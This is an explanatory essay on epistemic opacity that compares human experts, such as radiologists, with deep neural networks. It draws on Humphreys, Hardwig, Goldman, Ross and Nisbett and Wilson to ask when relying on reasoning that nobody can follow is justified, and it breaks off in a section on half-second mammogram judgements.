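# Individual and essential opacity in human experts and machine learning models

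## What does it mean for reasoning to be opaque, and to whom?

A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that matters for judging its result. Philosophers of science took up the term in the 2000s to describe computer simulations, whose calculations run too fast and too long for anyone to follow, and it is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence. One such argument is that people rightly rely on doctors, engineers and other experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, so they may rely on opaque AI in the same way. A common reply is that another doctor could follow the doctor's reasoning, whereas no human can follow the machine's. This reply depends on a distinction between individual opacity, which some other human can overcome, and essential opacity, which no human can overcome because of the limits of human minds.

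A radiologist sees a faint shadow near the top of the left lung on a chest X-ray, reads it as suspicious for cancer and asks for a CT scan. The patient can read the report but cannot tell whether a shadow of that shape is cause for alarm, whereas a second radiologist can. This second radiologist is a peer, someone with the training to assess a specialist's reasons in the same field. The peer can look at the ragged edge mentioned in the report, compare the image with an older film and judge whether each of these reasons is sound. To survey reasoning is to go through the relevant steps or reasons in this way, judging each one. Neither radiologist can survey the activity in the first radiologist's visual system that made the shadow stand out from the ribs and blood vessels.

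The patient's diagnosis depends on the work of the physicist who maintains the scanner, the radiologist, and the pathologist who examined a tissue sample. None of them could follow the whole process from scan to diagnosis, though for each part there is someone who can follow it.

Suppose the hospital also runs the image through a deep neural network, which returns a score of 0.87 for malignancy. The developer can read every number in the model file and repeat the calculation exactly, but may still have no idea of the reasons for the score, such as whether it came from the ragged edge or from a metal marker that a technician left in the corner of the image. The peer, by contrast, knows the radiologist's reasons but hardly any of the process behind them.

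A deep neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple calculations. For an X-ray, the input is the brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the total. In many networks, the function just replaces a negative total with zero. For example, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and constant 0.1 that receives 1 and 0.6 passes on 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the score. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. If every pixel of a 224-by-224 image feeds every one of 1,000 units, that layer alone has about 50 million weights, and the largest language models have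 hundreds of billions of parameters or more. In training, the developers start with random parameter values, run the network on examples with known answers, measure the error in its scores, and have a program calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. The program makes these changes and the process repeats many times. The developers therefore write the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but not the rule that the trained network uses to separate malignant shadows from harmless ones.

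### Two definitions

Most of the debate starts from a pair of definitions that Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave for processes in general. A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t "just in case X does not know at t" every one of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to X "if and only if it is impossible, given the nature of X," that X should know them all. Write E for the set of relevant elements and K(x, t, e) for "x knows element e at time t". Plain opacity is then

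$$\exists e \in E \;\; \neg K(X, t, e)$$

and essential opacity is

$$\neg \Diamond\, \exists t \;\, \forall e \in E \;\; K(X, t, e)$$

where the diamond means "it is possible, given the nature of X". Both formulas contain a person. Only plain opacity holds at a particular time, and so it can lapse: a patient who goes to medical school and specialises may read the same report ten years later with nothing missing. Neither definition has anything to do with whether the result is correct. As Vaassen (2022) notes, AI decision algorithms can deliver the right results and still give the people affected no insight into how they got there.

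Plain opacity is very common because one missing element is enough for it. When Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applied the idea to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, a reader who had no idea how phones, refrigerators or pasteurised milk worked asked whether they were opaque too. Schliesser answered that this kind of opacity is relative to the responsible agent. For example, a refrigerator is opaque to most owners but much less so to the person who repairs it.

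Humphreys's formulas concern one X at a time. To compare experts with networks, one also has to bring in other people, and then three situations come apart:

- Opaque to this person, though some human can follow. X lacks some element, but there is, or could be, one human y who knows every element: $\Diamond\, \exists y \; \forall e \; K(y, e)$. This is the patient with the radiologist's report.
- Open only to a group. No single human could know every element, but there could be a group G such that for every element somebody in it knows that element: $\Diamond\, \exists G \; \forall e \; \exists y \in G \; K(y, e)$. This is the hospital team.
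- Open to no human. There could not even be such a group.

The order of the quantifiers matters here. The patient's case needs one person for all the elements, and the hospital's needs only, for each element, a person. (Even a group needs somebody who knows that the parts fit together, if the fit is itself one of the relevant elements, and hospitals hold joint case meetings partly for this reason.)

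Even if a human could check any given step, it doesn't follow that some group of humans could check all the steps. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) gives the example of a coupled climate model that traces 400 years in half-hour steps. That takes about seven million steps, each with calculations for points all over the globe, though a schoolchild could check any one of the additions. Humphreys's claim that simulations are opaque is about the whole computation, which he says is so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans" can in practice reproduce or understand it. He sees a parallel with research teams in which no one person understands everything, but holds that the opacity has very different sources in the two cases.

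"Individual opacity" describes the patient's situation. Humphreys has no separate term for it and calls it epistemic opacity. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes it as accidental and remediable, since X can learn, and San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls it weak. These terms do not match exactly. San Pedro points out that essential opacity is logically a special case of weak opacity, so individual opacity has to mean weak opacity that is not essential. Koskinen's remedy is for X to learn, whereas individual opacity requires only that some human could follow the reasoning, even if X never will. Koskinen considers many current AI applications essentially opaque, as black boxes to their developers as well as their users.

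### Whose nature, how much time, which elements?

Whether that placement is right depends on how one fills in three phrases that the definitions leave loose.

"The nature of X" could mean the nature of a particular person or of human beings in general. A patient with advanced dementia cannot learn to follow the reasons behind a radiologist's report. The report is therefore essentially opaque to that patient on the personal reading, but only individually opaque on the general one. San Pedro leans towards the personal reading because agents can differ in their capacities and therefore in their epistemic natures. Beisbart suggests that when nobody names an X, opacity should mean opacity to a human being or scientist of average ability. In this third sense, a proof that only five living mathematicians can follow is opaque, though not to every human. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects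 of Transparency*, separates what individuals can follow, given their particular knowledge and interests, from what a whole population of agents can process. For comparing experts with networks, the useful question is whether any human could follow the reasoning, because essential opacity on the personal reading is too common to set a network apart from an ordinary radiologist.

Whether opacity is essential also depends on what "impossible" means. With unlimited time and paper, a person who never tired could work through anything that a digital computer does, since every step is elementary. At one multiplication a second, a billion of them would take about 32 years. If that counts as possible, no computation is essentially opaque, at least as far as its steps are concerned. Humphreys avoids this conclusion by considering what humans can do in practice, and Greif similarly takes "essential"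 to mean that there is no realistic way past the constraints. Schliesser's version is stricter still, because the responsible person must be able to survey the steps in a timely manner. By that standard, a ministry is opaque to a minister who is too busy to review its work in time. D. S. Battistoli objected in a comment under Schliesser's post that bureaucracies and language models differ, because a ruler can later send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did what it did, but no such auditor exists for a language model, however much time passes. The objection seems right about the concept, whatever future auditors can do (Schliesser did not want to rule them out), because opacity is essential only when it comes from a limit of the mind rather than a deadline.

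Tools also shift the boundary. The word "surveyable" entered this debate from the philosophy of mathematics, where Thomas Tymoczko used it in 1979 for proofs that mathematicians can check by hand. He denied that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was surveyable, since it involved more than 1,000 configurations that no human could work through in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied that the mathematicians had surveyed the configurations with a computer's help. Beisbart, who recounts the exchange, leaves open whether a scientist together with a computer can count as the X in the definition. Counting them together helps little unless the scientist can survey the computer's output.

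Humphreys grants that if somebody found exact formulas for a model that scientists can now only solve numerically, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. This makes more sense if "essential" means "out of reach by any method that humans now have" than if essential opacity follows from human nature, which the formulas would not change. On the first reading, a claim of essential opacity can turn out to have been premature.

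Whether a process counts as opaque depends most on what counts as its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys says that this varies with the kind of process, and gives the example of a step in a proof that one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart turns this into a dilemma about how finely to divide a simulation. If the elements are a few large chunks, such as the state of the model at a certain date, each is plainly relevant, but scientists can know them all. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

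The X-ray case also involves a more basic choice between the process that physically or computationally produces a judgement and the reasons that support it. The radiologist's process is a vast amount of nerve cell activity, and the reasons are the ragged edge, the growth since the last film and perhaps the patient's history of smoking. If every step of the process counts as relevant, then no human can survey the radiologist's process any better than the network's, and both are essentially opaque. Koskinen, following Helen Longino, notes that researchers' cognitive processes are not fully transparent even to the researchers themselves. If only reasons count, the radiologist's reasoning is open to any peer. The network's status then depends on whether its computation contains anything that counts as a reason, and on whether people can find it.

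The familiar contrast between an open expert and a closed machine is easiest to draw if we judge the radiologist by whether they can give reasons and the network by whether we can follow its steps. Using different standards may be defensible, but someone would have to show that the reasons a radiologist gives are connected with whatever produced the reading, and that a network has nothing comparable.

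Durán and Formanek proposed a definition, which Beisbart quotes and examines, that replaces the relevant elements with the steps of the justification. The definition works fairly well for a simulation. Its equations express what scientists assume about the climate or a star, and the calculation derives consequences from those assumptions, so checking the calculation is checking an argument. With a trained network, however, surveying every step does not amount to surveying the reasons. Somebody who checked all of the network's multiplications would have established that these parameters give this image a score of 0.87, but would have learned nothing about whether the shadow is malignant.

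### Disputes over the definition

Humphreys's definitions look like yes-or-no tests. San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees, since two people can know more or less about the same process, and one person can be more in the dark about some processes than about others. Essential opacity adds a floor: the agent's nature fixes a level below which opacity cannot fall. The worked example is a pendulum of length L swinging under gravity g, whose angle θ obeys

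$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \frac{g}{L}\sin\theta = 0.$$

In San Pedro's telling, a computer has to solve this numerically, step by step. For small swings sin θ is almost equal to θ. With θ in its place the equation has the solution

$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cos\left(\sqrt{g/L}\;t\right),$$

which anyone with some calculus can verify. San Pedro concludes that a modeller's know-how can reduce the opacity of a simulation and occasionally get rid of it.

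The example shows a bit less than that. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an error of about half a percent at 10 degrees and about a fifth at 60 degrees. The modeller has swapped one process for another that is easier to follow and nearly as accurate for small swings, but the numerical calculation for large swings is as opaque as before. San Pedro discusses the objection that the easier version is no longer a computer simulation. He also raises the objection that the expert's know-how may itself be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved from the simulation to the expert. A similar problem arises when developers build a simple, readable model to imitate a black box. Koskinen observes that as long as the original stays opaque, nobody can guarantee that the imitation represents how the original reached its conclusion.

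*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* takes a more deflationary view, attributing much of the opacity of complex simulations to modellers' failure to adopt sound software engineering. Where that is the explanation, the opacity was never essential, because people could have followed better-organised code. The argument applies less well to trained networks, because programmers don't write their parameters.

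Beisbart mainly objects that Humphreys's definition is too narrow, because a person can know all the elements of a process and still not understand it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked each one. Susan knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next. But she may not understand how the earlier value helped bring about the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if some computation had gone wrong. Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

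Scientists can often know why a model produced a result. For example, the climate model HadCM3 gave a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, and scientists can explain that figure by citing the starting conditions, the equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. They cannot explain it in detail through the computations or the physics of the hardware, because both are far too intricate. On Beisbart's account, understanding why requires more than knowing why. A scientist would have to be able to infer how the figure would change if clouds were treated differently, or what change in the set-up would have lowered it to 0.32 metres. Scientists can answer such questions by running the model again with new settings, but this takes a lot of computer time, and having to do it is a sign that the answers are hard to infer.

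This definition captures something that surveying alone leaves out, and it fits the X-ray example well. A peer can say that the shadow would probably be harmless if it had a smooth edge and hadn't grown since the last film. The developer may have to alter the image and run the network again to find out how such changes would affect the result. But the new definition makes the difference between individual and essential opacity a matter of degree of difficulty. Beisbart accepts this, and objects that defining opacity as impossibility leaves no way to overcome it. Yet to judge whether a network differs in kind from a radiologist, we need to distinguish "very hard" from "impossible for any human". Humphreys's form of definition makes that distinction, and we can keep it while requiring understanding as well as knowledge.

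In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects to the assumption, shared by Humphreys and Beisbart, that opacity comes from the limits of the agent studying a system. He argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from an agent's limits and would not change if those limits did. A possible example is a program that draws on random noise in its hardware and keeps no record of it, since no amount of intelligence would recover the lost values. If such cases exist, the fact that no human can follow a process does not by itself show that the limits of human minds are the reason.

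Greif takes nearly the opposite view, that opacity is a relation between particular agents and particular processes in real circumstances, and that even essential opacity does not depend on the process alone. A process opaque to every human might not be opaque to another kind of agent, such as an AI system. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a relation can depend on facts about the process as well as the agent, and a missing record is a fact about the process that makes it opaque to everyone. Alvarado's cases would show only that we cannot infer that a more capable agent could understand a process from the fact that no human can.

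Greif also uses Boge's distinction between having no insight into how a model operates and having no insight into what it represents. A model's computational elements are like the letters of an alphabet, which have no meaning individually. A developer who knows every parameter of the X-ray network may still have no idea which features of a lung they relate to.

Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) examines how far Humphreys's notion of opacity fits learned networks. The chapter starts with working scientists' complaints, such as the difficulty of predicting a model's outputs accurately, and treats them as symptoms, with Humphreys's opacity as a proposed diagnosis. Beisbart finds that the diagnosis applies to some forms of machine learning but accounts for only part of the trouble. Another part is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions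 of the models. This problem differs from having too many steps to check, because people may be able to find such descriptions without checking the steps. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart drives the blood in a circuit, long before anyone could describe a single muscle cell. Similarly, people might be able to understand a network at the level where its reasons, if it has any, would show up, even if no human could follow its multiplications.

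## Why is it reasonable to rely on an expert whose reasons you cannot follow?

A patient who cannot judge a radiologist's report of a shadow usually goes for the CT scan anyway, and few people would call that irrational. It is harder to explain why, because philosophers have often held that a rational person believes things on evidence, and this patient has no evidence about the shadow, only a report from someone who does. Much of the later discussion starts from the answer given in *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985).

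Hardwig proposes that a layperson B can have good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p, and that this is enough to make B's own belief in p rational. B's reasons are about A, not about p. For example, a patient knows that the radiologist trained for years, holds a hospital post and has looked at the film. B needs good reason to think that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get evidence for p. If the inquiry is simple, the person B relies on need not be an expert. Hardwig believes the service station attendant who has just checked his oil. An expert's inquiry has been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic", which makes the expert's view less likely to be wrong than an untrained person's but does not guarantee that it is right.

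Hardwig holds that B's belief can be rational even when B is in a very weak position:

1. B has not carried out the inquiry that would provide evidence for p.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become competent.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may not even be able to understand that evidence or how it supports p.

He puts himself in this position with relativity theory. He struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that any amount of effort would let him grasp the evidence for the theory. He is slightly better off with studies of how the mass media affect voters, since he can understand them but cannot tell whether they are any good. All four conditions are about B, and A still has all the evidence, so they describe what the previous section called individual opacity.

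Hardwig's main argument is that refusing to rely on experts would be worse. People in a complex society believe far more than any of them could check, so if beliefs like the patient's were irrational, people would become less rational the more their society found out. Kant advised people to think for themselves, but Hardwig argues that anyone who did so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A rational layperson will therefore sometimes decline to make up their own mind, even after thinking of an objection, because only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objection is good. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig advises suspending belief where possible, and he insists that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not settle the matter by self-diagnosis.

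Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are not evidence for p itself. This is doubtful, since the opinion of somebody who is usually right looks like evidence by any ordinary standard. But he says most of his argument still holds if one grants only that B's reasons depend on A's. His point that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence is more important here.

That "someone" may have to be a group. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment, and then around 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argues that in such cases either people can know things without having the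 evidence, or the community knows them and no individual does.

### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig later described a layperson's trust as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this conceded too much. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think the expert's reasons are good, or better than a rival's. Goldman tests this on a hard case, in which two supposed experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe without becoming an expert.

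His account distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check, from exoteric statements, which a novice may be able to check. Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the person's circumstances. In 2000, ordinary people could not have told whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell by looking up.

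Goldman lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because most of the premises are esoteric, but they can watch two experts debate. If one answers every point and the other leaves many unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that this inference is delicate, since well-coached witnesses also answer quickly and smoothly.

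The agreement of other experts seems like stronger evidence, but its worth depends on how they came to agree. Let H be the hypothesis that the shadow is malignant, and write X and Y for "the first expert believes H" and "the second expert believes H". The ratio that determines how far their joint opinion should move the novice is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

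The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone. The second is what Y's agreement adds, and it equals 1 if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. This is true of a guru's disciples, so the agreement of a thousand of them adds no weight to the guru's opinion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of such shadows are malignant, and that the first radiologist reports cancer in 80% of the malignant cases and 10% of the harmless ones. A report of cancer is then eight times as likely for a malignant shadow as for a harmless one, and it raises the probability of cancer from 10% to about 47%. A colleague who copies the report leaves the probability at 47%. An equally good colleague who reads the film without seeing the report, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first radiologist's, raises it to about 88% by also reporting cancer. A third colleague reads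 the report first and endorses it 95% of the time when it is right and half the time when it is wrong. This colleague's endorsement raises the probability from 47% to about 63%.

The last two colleagues illustrate the two routes to independence that Goldman describes. Another expert can reach the conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or can go through the first expert's reasons, look for objections that the first expert missed, and find that those objections fail. Only the second route requires anyone to be able to follow the first expert's reasons.

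Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, because examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Knowing who paid for a study can lead a novice to trust one expert less than another, but it helps little if a whole field shares the same bias.

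Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. People who could not have diagnosed their broken air conditioning can see that it works after the repair. There are tens of thousands of medicines, so a doctor who repeatedly picks one that helps is unlikely to be guessing. The novice thus learns that the expert has some method that works, without learning what it is. The novice can then also trust people whom experts with proven records train or recommend. But novices often cannot get these records. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

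The five sources differ in how much they depend on a peer who has assessed the expert's reasons:

| Source of evidence | Must a peer have assessed the expert's reasons? |
|---|---|
| Arguments | Yes. The opponent has to understand them well enough to attack them. |
| Agreement | Only if the second expert reached the conclusion by reviewing the first one's reasons. |
| Credentials and ratings | Usually, but often during training and not in the case at hand. A rating could also rest on results alone. |
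| Interests and biases | No. It is enough to know who pays or stands to gain. |
| Track record | No. It is enough to know the outcomes. |

A track record could therefore support trust in something whose reasons nobody can follow. In medicine, though, outcomes are often harder for laypeople to check than Goldman's repairs. A pathologist has to establish whether the shadow was cancer, so a patient who relies on the radiologist's record also relies on the pathologist. If the radiologist calls a shadow harmless and nobody takes a biopsy, it may be years before anyone can tell whether the radiologist was right.

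### What peers add

Hardwig noticed that scientists are often laypeople in one another's fields. Wagenknecht (2014) refined this point in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, drawing partly on her own observation of research groups. A scientist depends opaquely on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work and to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise, her dependence is translucent, though many cases fall in between. For example, a radiologist depends opaquely on the physicist who maintains the scanner but translucently on another radiologist who read half of the day's films.

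Even translucent dependence requires some trust. Jebeile (2018) explains in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* that a scientist with the right training can examine a colleague's photograph or data file, but she still has to assume that the colleague did the experiment properly. Scientists in the grey area question their colleagues and compare the answers with what they already know. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, describes their grounds as a mixture of first-order reasons (some grasp of the evidence) and second-order reasons (reasons to trust the person).

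With individual opacity, the patient's dependence on the radiologist is opaque, but another radiologist's dependence on that colleague is translucent. If no human could follow the reasoning, everyone's dependence would be opaque. The patient would then lose several things that other radiologists can provide and that a good track record does not replace.

Peers can find errors in a particular judgement. A track record may show that a radiologist is right nine times out of ten, but someone has to look at the film again to find out whether this judgement is wrong. Errors that nobody is in a position to notice can also spread. Jebeile gives the example of the Herschel space telescope, whose data passed through a series of teams before becoming images. A team that cannot assess what it receives from the previous team will build on any mistakes and pass them on. But peers also miss a good deal.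 Rolin notes that journals do not design peer review to audit every stage of the research.

An expert's colleagues can also find improper considerations in the expert's reasoning. Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant because of the neighbourhood the applicant lives in. If the applicant would have defaulted, the decision would count in favour of the officer's track record. But a colleague who goes through the file can ask what the neighbourhood had to do with it. Statistics on many decisions may reveal that an officer treats some groups worse than others, but they can't establish what happened in one case. Hardwig thinks that bias matters less among peers than between expert and layperson, because peers can test one another's arguments and biased colleagues "will be found out".

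When something goes wrong, peers can help to assign responsibility. If a radiologist misses a tumour, someone has to decide whether a competent reader could easily have missed it, whether the radiologist was careless, or whether the report was dishonest. These call for different responses, from none to the loss of a licence. Rolin (2014), replying to Wagenknecht in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, argues that scientists rightly presume their collaborators honest until there is evidence of deliberate distortion or gross negligence, and that an ordinary mistake is not such evidence. Someone therefore has to be able to distinguish an ordinary mistake from deliberate distortion or gross negligence. Koskinen and many other philosophers of science hold that people can only trust agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

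Finally, a peer can contest a judgement on the layperson's behalf. According to Hardwig, the patient may raise an objection, but only an expert can decide whether it is valid. If the radiologist who wrote the report were the only expert, the patient would have to accept that radiologist's assessment of the report. A second radiologist can turn the patient's worry into an objection that the first has to answer, and can judge the answer.

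Some of this depends on experts stating the reasons that actually led to their decisions, and it is far from certain that they do. A loan officer who has learned not to mention neighbourhoods may still be influenced by them. Finding errors depends less on whether the stated reason was the original one, because a shadow's growth since the last film is a good reason for a scan, whatever first made the radiologist notice it.

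### The expert analogy

People who argue about whether AI should be more transparent than human beings usually have ordinary decisions in mind, where we expect a person to give an explanation that most others can understand. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that experts are a better comparison. They often cannot give such an explanation either, and people still leave their homes when meteorologists forecast a hurricane. Her argument, which is the fullest version of the expert analogy considered here, can be set out like this:

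1. Laypeople reasonably rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, even when the stakes are high.
2. This is reasonable because they have good grounds for thinking the experts trustworthy. The grounds come from the nature of expertise and from institutions that verify it, and not from understanding the experts' reasons or from faith in their moral goodness.
3. The main ethical purpose of transparency in AI is to show whether a system is trustworthy, so transparency is dispensable where people can establish trustworthiness in some other way.
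4. The features that make experts trustworthy, and the means of verifying them, are not uniquely human. Some opaque AI systems could have these features, and institutions could verify that they do.
5. There is no other difference between experts and AI that makes it reasonable to rely on opaque reasoning in the one case and never in the other.
6. Therefore it can be reasonable to rely on opaque AI, even when the stakes are high.

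The third premise treats transparency as a proxy for trustworthiness. According to Ross, whether a diagnostic tool is trustworthy depends on how accurate it is, whether small changes in the input make it unreliable, and whether its training data were broad and representative. Understanding the tool is one way to become confident about these things. Patients become confident about doctors differently, by knowing that a well-run society doesn't let people without the necessary expertise become doctors.

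For the fourth premise, Ross must explain what would make a program an expert. She sees no special difficulty in Hardwig's requirement of sustained and systematic inquiry, because these models find patterns in data. Verification is harder. Professional bodies grant credentials to human experts and can withdraw them, as when a court disbars a lawyer. Ross points to early counterparts for AI, such as the technical standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for a regulation, but concedes that they lack the long history that has earned human institutions trust. She tentatively suggests measuring a model's history in epochs (passes through the training data) instead of years. This seems a poor substitute, because each epoch normally repeats the same examples, whereas a track record consists of new cases.

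Her other suggestion is to build several opaque models with different designs and training data and see whether they agree, which would not require anyone to follow the models' reasoning. Under Goldman's formula, their agreement counts as evidence to the extent that the models do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions by asking what an authority is. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises Hauswald's argument that AI can function as an epistemic authority because the knowledge gap, opacity and deference resemble those found with human authorities. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) draws on Jäger's definition, which says roughly that a source is an authority for someone if they correctly believe it is able and willing to help them because it is in a much better position to know. Neither account requires that a third party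 be able to check the authority's reasons.

Ross does not conclude that people may use opaque AI wherever it performs well. She adapts Hardwig's conditions on the layperson into three conditions on the task:

- Neither humans nor transparent models have performed the task on the scale at which the opaque model would perform it.
- Transparent models are not practically capable of performing it.
- We cannot explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time that the task allows.

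Hardwig's conditions describe a layperson who lacks evidence that somebody else has. Under Ross's conditions, everyone is in the layperson's position, so the chain of authority would have to end with the model itself. The main question about the fifth premise, which Koskinen would reject, is whether this difference makes the analogy fail.

The conditions rule out an opaque model where a readable one would do as well, taking speed, accuracy and fairness together. This may be common. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Ross cites, wrote in 2019 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. The conditions also rule out a model that its developers could explain but haven't spent the money to explain. If a use passes these tests, the benefits of success must still exceed both the losses from failure and the losses from leaving the task undone, and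 people must keep watching for biased results.

Ross expects many of the notorious existing uses of opaque AI to fail. The troubling uses she discusses include decisions on loans, jobs and parole, where a program might combine an applicant's postcode and university in a way that amounts to judging by race. Robbins, another philosopher, would keep opaque programs out of all such morally sensitive decisions, because we have to make sure that the decisions don't rest on inappropriate considerations. Ross rejects a blanket ban. She argues that unfairness is one serious harm among several, and that another is losing the good that opaque AI might do in areas such as public health, extreme weather forecasting and food production.

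The network that scores chest X-rays could meet the conditions in some settings but not in others. A hospital with enough radiologists would fail the first condition, because people there already read films on the scale required. A national screening programme with far more films than readers might meet it. The case for the network would then depend on whether a readable program could do the job and whether anyone could explain the network in time.

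## How much of an expert's reasoning can peers recover?

One reply to the expert analogy is that other doctors can find out how a doctor reasoned. They can ask the doctor for reasons, or try to infer them from the patient's scans or the pattern of the doctor's past decisions. Psychologists have found serious problems with asking. Inferring the reasons succeeds more often than one might expect, but the inferred reasons may differ from the doctor's actual thinking.

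### Asking for reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their view, someone who explains a choice usually looks for a plausible cause and reports it, much as an onlooker would.

In one of their studies, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such tests, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected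 answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, which is closer to expert problem-solving. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Every one of these people credited the twirled weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

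We can't infer from these experiments how often people misreport their reasons, since Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong. The study they report that is most relevant to peers, run by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people who made a judgement with outsiders. Women read a long file on a job applicant. The researchers varied five facts in it, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the file guessed what the effects would be.

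| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports were accurate for the intelligence rating, but so were the observers' guesses, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were nearly useless but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers could apply the same standard to a language model's account of its own answers.

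Critics objected that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons. The design also allowed the researchers to estimate only the average effect of the spilled coffee, because each reader could read a file for the first time only once and they had to compare different groups of readers. A particular reader may therefore have been right about her own case.

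Few of these people were experts making judgements in their own field. On experts, Nisbett and Wilson rely on a 1971 review of studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, that compared how much weight people thought they gave each indicator with the weights that best predicted their decisions. All the studies that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that these professionals were partly right because their teachers had told them which indicators ought to matter.

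If this is correct, experts' reports are most accurate about the rules their peers also learned, which is where peers need the reports least. They are least reliable about influences that no textbook lists as a reason, such as the order in which a radiologist read the day's films. A peer who relies only on the expert's account will tend to miss the same influences the expert missed.

### Mammograms seen for half a second

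Radiologists often have a hunch that a mammogram is abnormal before they find anything wrong with it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) tested these hunches in four experiments with 49 breast imaging specialists. The radiologists saw each image for half a second and rated how likely it was to be abnormal. In three of the experiments they also clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality. The images came from 120 cases, half of them with subtle abnormalities.

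The researchers measured performance with a statistic called d′:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here H is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist flags, F is the share of normal images mistakenly flagged, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and the radiologists scored about 1. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), a hospital's account of the research, reports that they identified about 75% of the abnormal mammograms. With a d′ of 1, a radiologist who flags 75% of the abnormal images will also flag about 37% of the normal ones. This performance is well above chance but far too inaccurate for a diagnosis, as Evans and colleagues stress.

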